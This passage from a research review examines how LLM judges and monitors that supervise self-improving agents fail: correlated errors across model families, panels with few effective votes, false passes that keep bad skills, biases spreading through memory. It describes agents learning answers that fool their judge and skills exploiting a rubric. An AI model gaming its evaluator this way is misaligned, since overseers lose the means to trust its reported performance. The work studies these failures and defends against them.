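### From animal names to real verdicts

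The average transfer was tiny, at 0.016, which means that the relative probability of the two animals' names differed by about 3 percent between the two agents. When Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in twelve combinations, the choice of animal shifted in only two, by less than one percentage point each. Neither shift remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The effect also varied so much between runs that a developer who trained a single agent couldn't tell it from chance.

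The agents had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and a judge that returns the log-probability of a list is unlike one that reads an answer and assesses its quality. But the exact scores may not be essential. When Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with ranks, transfer stayed about the same in both combinations they tested. Nobody has shown the effect with a judge that ranks essays or one that scores them from 1 to 10. A ranking of eight essays could in principle pass on a trait through the order, while scores from 1 to 10 would produce many ties and lose much of that information.

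Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits less harmless than a favourite animal, using judges whose prompts expressed a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive. At the end of training, they found an effect on how the agent described its own manner in six of twelve combinations, four in the judge's direction and two in the opposite direction. Where the agent's implied choice between two descriptions of itself moved in the judge's direction, the shift was at most one percentage point.

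### Character and family

Developers also deliberately train models to have a character, meaning particular dispositions and values. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character shifted its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family. Judges were also no better at recognising the author's character when the author came from their own family.

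Two judges from one family can therefore apply different standards, so a developer might change what an agent learns by retraining the judge's character without switching families. Garg didn't train any agents on the scores, so the size of that effect is unknown. Garg ran the experiment because of a problem with using models to supervise other models. A model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can, so the best monitor for an agent may be one built on the same base model, but that monitor may also share the agent's dispositions and blind spots.

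## Whether a judge from another family makes independent errors

The usual reason for choosing a judge from another family is that it should fail on different cases. Its developer trained it on partly different data with different methods, so it may catch a mistake that the agent and other models in the agent's family would miss. Suppose two judges each accept 20 percent of false claims. Both will accept the same false claim only 4 percent of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 percent of the time if their mistakes are identical, in which case the second judge adds nothing. Real pairs of models usually fall between these extremes.

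### How often models make the same mistakes

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* using only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Their data covered 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford benchmark. On the Hugging Face questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, while picking among the wrong options at random would have produced a match 13 percent of the time. On HELM, the figures were 60 and 33 percent.

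On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6, after adjustment for accuracy and size. "Architecture" here seems to mean the base design a model builds on, such as Llama. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers about 13.6 points more often than two models of average accuracy. A stronger judge from another family makes fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be more like a strong agent's.

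Some of this overlap would occur even without shared training. Certain wrong options are plausible enough to mislead any model, and when the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error. Models from different developers can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

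Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which takes into account the probability that a model gives each option. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the probability that two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities, and let $c_{\text{exp}}$ be the same figure for two unrelated models that are equally accurate. Then

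$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each assign the right answer a probability of 70 percent on average, and every question has four options. Unrelated models would agree $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 / 3 = 52$ percent of the time. If these two models agree 64 percent of the time, their CAPA is $0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25$.

Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges accepted more answers from models that resembled them, and the correlation between resemblance and acceptance averaged 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, because strong models tend to resemble strong judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was significant for all nine judges. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71 percent of the answers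 by Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent to Qwen's 41 percent).

The control for accuracy is imperfect because the models reasoned step by step in their written answers but not in the multiple-choice test. A model that benefits a lot from reasoning may therefore have deserved a higher mark than its multiple-choice score suggests. The remaining effect could also come from a judge sharing the mistaken belief behind a wrong answer, rather than from favouritism.

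Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, possibly because developers use similar data for that training. If it has continued since 2025, using a judge from another family now provides less independence than these studies measured.

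Another of their experiments supports outside supervision more directly. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, above the smaller models' 79.2 percent. The gain was larger when the two models were less alike, although the correlation between similarity and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in their accuracy. A supervisor with different knowledge can therefore teach a model more, at least when it labels a fixed set of questions.

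### A different kind of network

Most current language models are transformers, so switching developers usually leaves the basic design of the network unchanged. Goel and colleagues made a small comparison with Mamba, a design that updates a running summary as it reads, whereas a transformer looks back at all the earlier words. They compared a Mamba model from the Falcon family with a Falcon transformer, and both with transformers from two other families:

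| Pair | CAPA, base versions | CAPA, instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that a different architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse, since the Mamba model was more similar to its Falcon relative than to Llama or Mistral. But their table also shows that the Mamba model was less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the Falcon transformer was, so architecture may still matter.

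The evidence is too limited to settle the question. It comes from two versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mamba model, and the comparison has no error margins. Goel and colleagues chose Llama and Mistral models that were about as accurate as the Mamba model, but they don't report matching the Falcon transformer's accuracy. If that transformer was more accurate, this alone could have made it more similar to the Llama and Mistral models. Goel and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and they didn't use a Mamba model as a judge.

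### What lower correlation is worth

Less correlated errors help only if fewer false claims get past both judges. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. For a false claim, let $E_1$ be 1 if the first judge accepts it and 0 if not, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second judge. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each judge accepts. The standard deviation of $E_1$ is $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$, so the correlation between the two judges' errors is

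$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both accept}) - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

Rearranging gives the rate of shared error:

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each judge accepts 20 percent of false claims, the total is $0.04 + 0.16\rho$. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 then reduces the share of false claims that both judges accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent.

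A more accurate judge can reduce shared error as much as a more independent one. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second judge accepts only 15 percent of false claims, shared error falls to 8.1 percent. Switching to a judge from another family can increase shared error if the new judge is less accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models assessed claims from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension and film reviews. To compare families, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activity for true claims and the average for false ones. A logistic probe learns directly which combination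 of signals best separates true claims from false ones.

With mass-mean probes, the correlation fell from 0.36 for pairs within a family to 0.26 for pairs from different families, the same change as in the example, but shared error fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared error rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

The benefit was smaller than expected partly because two of the families had only one model each. Those two models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. The following figures leave them out:

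| Probe | Pair | Overlap by chance | Extra from correlation | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Even in this fairer comparison, the benefit was about one point with one type of probe and zero with the other. That gain was no longer significant when the researchers compared only models of similar size. Shared error ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across pairs and datasets, so a developer would learn much more from testing a particular judge than from knowing its family.

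Judges in self-improvement loops give written verdicts, so results from probes may not apply to them exactly. Even when both methods accepted the same share of claims, written verdicts had more shared error than mass-mean probes (13.3 percent against 9.1). Nearly all of the difference came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts.

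Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a check for shared errors that doesn't need an answer key. Developers ask two judges about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both judges accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum rate of shared error. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the written verdicts on which a typical pair agreed were false, and the check could confirm 2 to 11 percent.

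### Panels from several families

If one outside judge adds little independence, a developer might try several. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human answer. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of effective votes is

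$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the number of effective votes above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The nine judges had 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes on two similar datasets. Asking them to reason first made their errors more alike and reduced the number of effective votes on the main dataset to 1.94.

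Errors were only slightly more correlated within families (about 0.44) than across them (0.39), but the first figure comes from only two pairs of judges. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). Some of the overlap may come from judges reading ambiguous sentences the same way, which isn't clearly a mistake. But even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

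The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time on the main dataset, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2 to 77.7 percent and by 91.2 to 88.7 percent.

Earlier results were more favourable to panels. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel also showed less bias towards its own members' families. These results are compatible with Kohli's, because a single large judge isn't necessarily the best judge for a task. Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best judge. A developer without them might choose a worse one, and a panel reduces that risk.

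A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling data for online shops, used 21 combinations of judge models and prompts. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. The difference between the within-family and cross-family correlations is larger here than in Kohli's study, perhaps because some of the pairs within a family were the same model with different prompts.

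Choosing a panel's members carefully may help more than adding judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges on the same three kinds of task had only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. When they replaced at most two members of small panels made up of the most accurate judges, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and another measure of diversity rose by 25 to 56 percent. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate individually, while the replacements ranked fifteenth or lower. The strongest judges had duplicated one another, so a weaker judge with different errors was more useful, but finding one required items with known answers.

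### When an outside judge does help

Lu and colleagues saw the largest benefit with judges from other families. They measured "verifier gain", the accuracy of the answers that a judge accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. Gorbett and colleagues measured only a tiny benefit, but they made a different comparison, so the two results may not conflict.

Gorbett and colleagues compared judges from the same family with judges from different families, on claims that none of the models had written. Lu and colleagues also included self-judging, where the judge has just produced every wrong answer it evaluates. Switching from self-judging to any other judge could therefore help a lot, even if switching from a same-family judge to one from a different family helps only a little.

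An agent may also have checked its answer before giving it, and another check by the same model adds little if it only repeats the first. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's answers and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 or 2 percent for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The type of task matters too, since judges brought larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a fact usually requires knowing it. Many claims in Gorbett and colleagues' datasets require knowledge or an understanding of a text, so an outside judge had less opportunity to catch errors by checking the work.

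Part of the advantage that Lu and colleagues found may come from how accurate the judged agents already were. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. If an agent is right half the time, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 50 to 75 percent. If the agent is right 90 percent of the time, accuracy rises only to about 96 percent. A strong model that judges itself is filtering a strong agent's answers, while its average gain across other families includes weaker agents with more room to improve.

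This can't explain all of their findings, however, because judges were also more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across families. Similarity between solutions may therefore be a better guide than the developer's name when choosing a judge.

### Answers that have learned to pass

The studies of shared errors used fixed claims or answers from models that had not trained on the judge's verdicts. In a self-improvement loop, the agent learns which answers its judge accepts, so the error rates in the formula change during training. Suppose the first judge comes to accept 90 percent of the agent's wrong answers, while a second judge accepts 30 percent. If their errors are independent, both judges accept 27 percent of the wrong answers. Correlated errors could raise that share by at most 3 percentage points, because the second judge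 rejects the other 70 percent.

The second judge's error rate on the trained agent's answers matters much more. If training raises it from 30 to 60 percent, shared error rises to between 54 and 60 percent, assuming the errors aren't negatively correlated. Zhou's experiment suggests this can happen, since a three-family panel accepted more wrong answers after the agent trained on its own verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more correlated on answers written by the model under review, but they did not test that case. Before relying on an outside judge, a developer would need to measure its false-positive rate on the agent's answers before and after training.

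## When a judge's bias builds up in an agent's skills, memory and strategies

A mistaken verdict does the most harm when it leads the agent to save a skill, a memory or a strategy weight. How the agent discards what it has learned largely determines whether a small bias grows or fades.

### A small bias, repeated

Suppose an agent can write brief or long answers that are equally good, but the judge picks the long one 55 percent of the time. Let $x$ be the logarithm of the odds that the agent writes a long answer. It starts at zero, rises by 0.1 each time the long answer wins and falls by 0.1 each time the brief one wins, so it rises by 0.01 per round on average. The agent writes long answers about 73 percent of the time after 100 rounds and 95 percent after 300.

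Now suppose the agent also forgets 5 percent of its accumulated preference in each round:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + 0.01$$

On average, $x$ then stops rising at 0.2, where the agent writes long answers only 55 percent of the time. If the developer switches to a fair judge, this agent loses half of its remaining preference in about 14 rounds. The agent that never forgets stays near 95 percent, because fair verdicts push it equally in both directions.

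Forgetting at a fixed rate also loses good lessons, so some agents drop a skill only once it has failed too often. But if the judge decides what counts as a failure, the bias that led an agent to save a bad skill can also keep the agent from dropping it.

### Bad skills that appear to succeed

*Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when an agent never removes skills based on their results. Its library keeps growing, it retrieves the wrong skills more often, and its performance stagnates. The paper cites a benchmark on which skills written by language models brought no gain, while skills curated by humans raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points.

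The same team then studied agents that do remove bad skills but rely on a judge to detect failures. In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) started with a deterministic reward, which always gives the same work the same verdict, and deliberately corrupted some verdicts, so any effect had to come from those errors. The main task was writing reports without a reference answer, and they repeated the test on code generation.

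Removing bad skills still worked when the judge wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected work at the same rate. But false passes, where the judge accepts failed work, prevented this removal once they exceeded a sharp threshold, and collecting more verdicts didn't help.

Simple arithmetic shows how such a threshold can arise. *Beyond Gain* (2026) describes the removal rule as based on "net success", presumably passes minus failures on tasks where the agent used the skill. Under such a rule, a skill goes when it fails more often than it passes. The table shows how many of 100 uses a judge would pass, on average, for a bad skill that works 20 percent of the time and a good one that works 80 percent of the time:

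| Judge's errors | Bad skill | Good skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 (removed) | 80 (kept) |
| 40% of all verdicts, in both directions | 44 (removed) | 56 (kept) |
| 40% of failures passed | 52 (kept) | 88 (kept) |
| 40% of successes failed | 12 (removed) | 48 (removed) |

Errors in both directions pull both skills towards 50 passes but never past it. One-sided errors can push a skill past 50, and more data only makes the wrong pass rate more precise. A false failure can make the agent lose a good skill, but the agent can write it again, while a false pass leaves no sign that anything went wrong.

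If the judge never fails good work, a skill that works with probability $p$ survives whenever the judge's false-positive rate exceeds $(0.5-p)/(1-p)$. Under this rule, Qwen3-4B, which accepted 65 percent of wrong answers before Zhou trained it, would keep a skill that never worked. A lower removal threshold makes the problem worse. *SkillMentor* (2026) deletes a skill only when its success rate falls below 5 percent. If a judge decided what counted as success, a false-positive rate of 5 percent would be enough to keep every skill.

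Comparing the agent's pass rate with and without the skill would be safer. If the judge's error rates are the same in both cases, the measured difference is smaller than the true one but has the same sign. With Qwen3-4B's error rates, a skill that lowered success by 10 points would appear to lower it by about 3. The comparison becomes unreliable if the skill makes failed work more convincing, because the judge then passes a larger share of failures when the agent uses the skill.

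Zhang and colleagues also found that the damage is hard to see. The average quality of the agent's work held steady, falling only where false passes also kept the agent from creating new skills, presumably because it creates them in response to failures. A limit on the size of the skill library can also hide the problem, since the agent keeps evicting skills to make room even when it has stopped removing bad ones. The researchers suggest an easy check before deployment: inserting known defects into finished work and counting how many the judge passes.

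The researchers introduced the errors themselves in the study's controlled test, so they didn't vary the judge's identity. The results imply that a judge's family matters here to the extent that it changes the false-positive rate, but they can't show which family has the lower rate. Lu and colleagues found that strong models accept more wrong answers from themselves, which suggests that self-judging could be riskier, but nobody has tested this on a library of skills.

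### Long answers in memory

An agent's memory can also pass a bias to another agent. In *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026), DeepSeek-chat wrote four answers to each of 20 open-ended questions. An artificial evaluator picked the answer with the highest score after adding a bonus for length, and a fair evaluator picked the answer with the highest score without the bonus. Each evaluator's set of chosen answers was stored in a separate memory. A second agent then answered questions using one memory or the other, and the contagion measure, Γ, was the distance between its results in the two cases.

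For length bias, Γ averaged 13.18 over three runs with different random seeds, with a 95 percent interval from 9.05 to 21.10. When a language model summarised the memories before storage, Γ fell by 84 percent to 2.03. For authority bias, a preference for phrases such as "studies show", Γ was exactly zero in all 15 controlled runs. The abstract reports 11.45 for authority bias, but that figure comes from a single earlier run that Liu couldn't reproduce.

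The length effect is probably small. Liu defines Γ as a distance between evaluator scores that range from 0 to 1, so a value of 13 isn't possible on that scale. If the unit is words, the second agent's answers differed by about 13 words. The stored answers averaged 298 words with the biased evaluator and 290 with the fair one, so the bias had barely changed what went into memory. Γ was 9.7 and 6.82 in two other tests of what seems to be much the same condition.

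The zeros raise the same doubt as those in Liu's original experiment. The agent generated its answers at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so the four candidates may have been almost identical. If both evaluators picked the same answers, the bias would not have reached the memory, the two memories would match, and Γ would be zero whatever the second agent did. Liu reports that all the candidates in the authority tests scored about the same, which fits this explanation.

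This also weakens the finding that newer models are "immune". Γ for length bias was zero with DeepSeek V4-Pro over three seeds and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one run. These models may ignore the length of the examples they retrieve, as Liu suggests, or the evaluators may have had nothing to choose between.

Summarising may not remove every kind of bias. It shortened long answers, but in the authority test it raised the density of phrases such as "studies show" from 3.2 to 5.1 per 100 words. A summary tends to keep the main claims, along with the phrases attached to them.

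Liu varied the agent's model but not the judge's identity, since both evaluators were formulas. The results imply that any judge with a strong enough length bias could affect later agents through memory. They can't show whether outside judges or self-judges are more likely to have that bias.

### Chains of agents

A bias might also pass from agent to agent if each one judges the next. Liu tested this in *Contagion Networks* with three copies of DeepSeek-chat given different preference instructions. Agent A judged B for 20 rounds, B then judged C, and C judged A. In the first run, the coefficients for how far each agent's strategy weights moved were 0.254, 0.113 and 0.191. Their product was 0.0055, and the average product over four runs was 0.0126. Liu concludes that less than 1.7 percent of the original preference remains at the end of the chain.

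The product doesn't measure whether A's preference reached the end of the chain. Each coefficient measures only distance, so C could move a long way without moving towards what A preferred. Any three numbers well below 1 also have a small product. Three links at the coin-flip average of 0.169 would give 0.0048, close to the first run's result. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with A preferring a different strategy and see whether the last agent changed accordingly.

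Liu calls the opposite outcome a cascade, in which agents that all judge one another converge on one strategy. The evidence for this is weaker. In the only run where every agent judged every other, strategy diversity, measured by entropy, fell by 0.9 to 1.6 percent. A single strategy gained over 85 percent of the weight only in a numerical simulation. In a pilot with ten programming problems and one seed, three agents from different families succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts before the chain and 9 of 30 afterwards, so the drift didn't visibly harm their work.

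These same three copies made up the committee that reduced the spread of preferences by about 69 percent over four runs. Their preferences were nearly identical, with cosine similarities from 0.966 to 0.993, where 1 means the same direction, so Liu attributes the reduction to averaging rather than diversity. But the committee decided by majority vote, and the majority of three coin flips is as random as a single flip. Majority voting therefore can't reduce drift caused by chance, and the size of the reduction remains unexplained.

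Judge identity varied in the mixed group of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude, where the coefficients for single pairs were 0.12 to 0.19. In the group of DeepSeek copies, they were 0.14 to 0.30. Coin flips produced coefficients of about the same size, so the difference between the groups doesn't show which kind of judge causes more drift.

### Weighting verdicts by confidence

If small biases accumulate because every verdict counts fully, one remedy is to make uncertain verdicts count less. Liu (2026), in *Calibrating the Evaluator*, asked the judge for the probability $c$ that the first answer was better and changed the strategy's weight by $0.08(2c-1)$. The weight moves by 0.08 in either direction when the judge is certain and stays the same when it is undecided. About 31 percent of the judge's probabilities were between 0.4 and 0.6.

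The paper's text says that this reduced the coupling coefficient γ by 23 to 31 percent. Its table gives reductions of 20 and 49 percent, averaged over five seeds:

| Update rule | γ, text to visual | γ, visual to text |
|---|---|---|
| Wins add 8%, losses subtract 4% | 0.924 | 1.580 |
| Wins and losses both count 6% | 0.868 | 1.024 |
| Weighted by confidence | 0.744 | 0.806 |

The middle row matters because the confidence rule also treats wins and losses equally. Compared with that row, the reductions are 14 and 21 percent. Equal steps alone account for nearly three-quarters of the improvement from visual to text.

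Some of the rest may come from smaller steps. The judge's average confidence was 0.64 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, and a verdict at 0.64 moves the weight by only about 0.02. Smaller steps reduce drift under any judge, including a random one. A control with small steps and ordinary verdicts would show whether confidence adds anything.

Liu suggests that the remaining γ of about 0.8 reflects real preferences, on which the judge states high confidence. But it is also close to the 0.82 that the earlier estimate gives for coin flips, although smaller steps should lower that figure too. Either way, the method can't remove a bias when the judge states high confidence in the biased verdicts. The calibration step adjusts the stated confidence using the judge's last ten comparisons, but it apparently checks that confidence against the judge's own verdicts, so it adds no outside evidence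 about which answer was better.

The method is cheap, at roughly 10 dollars for about 7,200 judge calls. But the paper is inconsistent about which models it used. In the abstract and the table, GLM5.2 judged DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while in the description of the experiment, GPT-4o judged DeepSeek-chat. Each account has only one judge, so the study doesn't test whether confidence weighting works better with a self-judge or an outside one.

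### Revising the metric along with the skills

An agent can learn to exploit a fixed measure of quality. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the measure change as well. Its metric combines small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of flaw. A search tries different combinations and favours those that agree with ten reference items and with the consensus on unlabelled work. The researchers then check the result against further reference items not used in the search.

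The tests covered programming, database queries and report writing. With the evolved metric, the agent achieved 88 to 110 percent of the improvement that the same skill-learning loop produced with correct answers or the best available rubric.

When the researchers removed the safeguards based on the reference items, the metric no longer detected anything useful. Even with these safeguards, the agent learned skills that exploited the rubric for reports. An independent judge caught this, and adding one detector fixed it. Another, task-aware judge then preferred the new reports to those from before the skill learning in 77 percent of the pairs where it picked a winner.

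An independent judge was clearly useful here, but the study didn't compare judges from different families in that role. The judge's independence may have come from being a different model or simply from being outside the loop.

Changing the judge too quickly can also cause problems. In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) simulated an agent and a judge that learn together, both small neural networks. The only possible answers were 4,096 sequences of four symbols, so Sarr could calculate true quality exactly. Over five seeds, the judge's scores kept rising while true quality levelled off after the first round.

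| Condition | True quality at the end |
|---|---|
| Judge learns with the agent | 1.59 |
| Judge never changes | 1.61 |
| Average of several judges | 1.75 |
| Judge updates once per ten agent updates | 1.91 |
| The same, with corrections from a few true labels | 1.98 |

Sarr varied how the simulated judges learned and how many there were. When there were several, they differed only in their random starting weights. Averaging several judges helped mainly by improving one bad run and didn't raise the best result. Slower updates helped more. The simulation has no language models or model families, so it can suggest what to test in a real loop but can't show how large the effects would be.

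### A separate judge for the final report

Ren and colleagues recommend that developers never use the same judge both to drive the learning and to report the results. The final judge could be a more capable model or use a different rubric, and developers should check it against tasks with known answers. This advice comes from a survey, not an experiment. Using a separate final judge doesn't prevent the agent from learning a bias, but it gives developers a chance to notice it.

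In *Autorubric* (2026), a language model revised an agent's instructions for writing reviews, using Gemini 3 Flash's grades as feedback. As a check, a different model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded new reviews. By its grades, the revisions raised the score from 0.58 to 0.74, just below the 0.78 for instructions curated by experts. The improvement therefore didn't come only from matching Gemini's preferences.

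*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) studied agents that rewrite their skills for up to 30 rounds without feedback. Some content disappeared, and the amount lost depended on whether the model tended to include that content when writing a skill from scratch. Skills can therefore change in a biased way without any judge. To check the measurement, two more judges labeled what each skill had kept. On the rewritten skills, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with the main labels 87.2 percent of the time, and Claude Haiku 5.5, from another family, agreed 82.4 percent of the time. The pattern of loss was the same under every judge's labels.

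Both studies switched judges only when measuring results. They support using a second judge to confirm a finding, but they can't show how the agents would have developed if the second judge had guided them. Answers that fool the first judge can also fool the second, as they did in Zhou's experiment.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed agent

If an agent's scores fall, either the agent or the judge may have changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes these cases with anchors, a fixed set of items that humans have already scored. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals. The items and the human scores never change, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

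Developers often check this gap with a standard statistical test after every new observation. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, and the chances add up. In Li's experiments, this practice raised false alarms in 75 percent of the runs where nothing had changed. The alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. If $y$ is the judge's score and $h$ the human score, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is $g = (y-h+1)/2$. With a starting average of $q$, a bet of size $\lambda$ that the judge has become harsher multiplies the stake by

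$$1 + \lambda\,(q - g)$$

If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average and is unlikely ever to become large. With one scoring criterion, if the developer accepts a 5 percent risk of ever raising a false alarm, the alarm goes off when the stake reaches 40 times its starting value. If the judge becomes 0.1 points harsher, $g$ falls by 0.05, and a bet of size 1 makes the stake grow by 5 percent with each anchor. The alarm would then go off after about 76 anchors.

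A second process monitors the agent's scores for a decline. If both this alarm and the anchor alarm go off, the method attributes the change to the judge unless the anchor alarm comes much later. It detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the agent. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second task, summarisation. Monitoring cost about 64 percent as much as having the strong judge score everything. A cheaper version cost 21 percent as much but was less sensitive.

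Li varied the judge's version and prompt, but both versions were Google models, and no agent learned from the verdicts. The same method would work for a switch between model families. It could also have helped with Liu's GPT-4o results from May and June, because sending a few fixed pairs of answers through the same gateway would have shown whether the verdicts had changed.

For a self-improving agent, though, anchors miss two of the problems described above. A bias the judge had from the start is already part of the starting average, so it never triggers an alarm. And if the agent learns to fool an unchanged judge, its scores go up while the anchors' scores stay the same. To catch that, developers also need people or an automatic check to assess the agent's newest answers.
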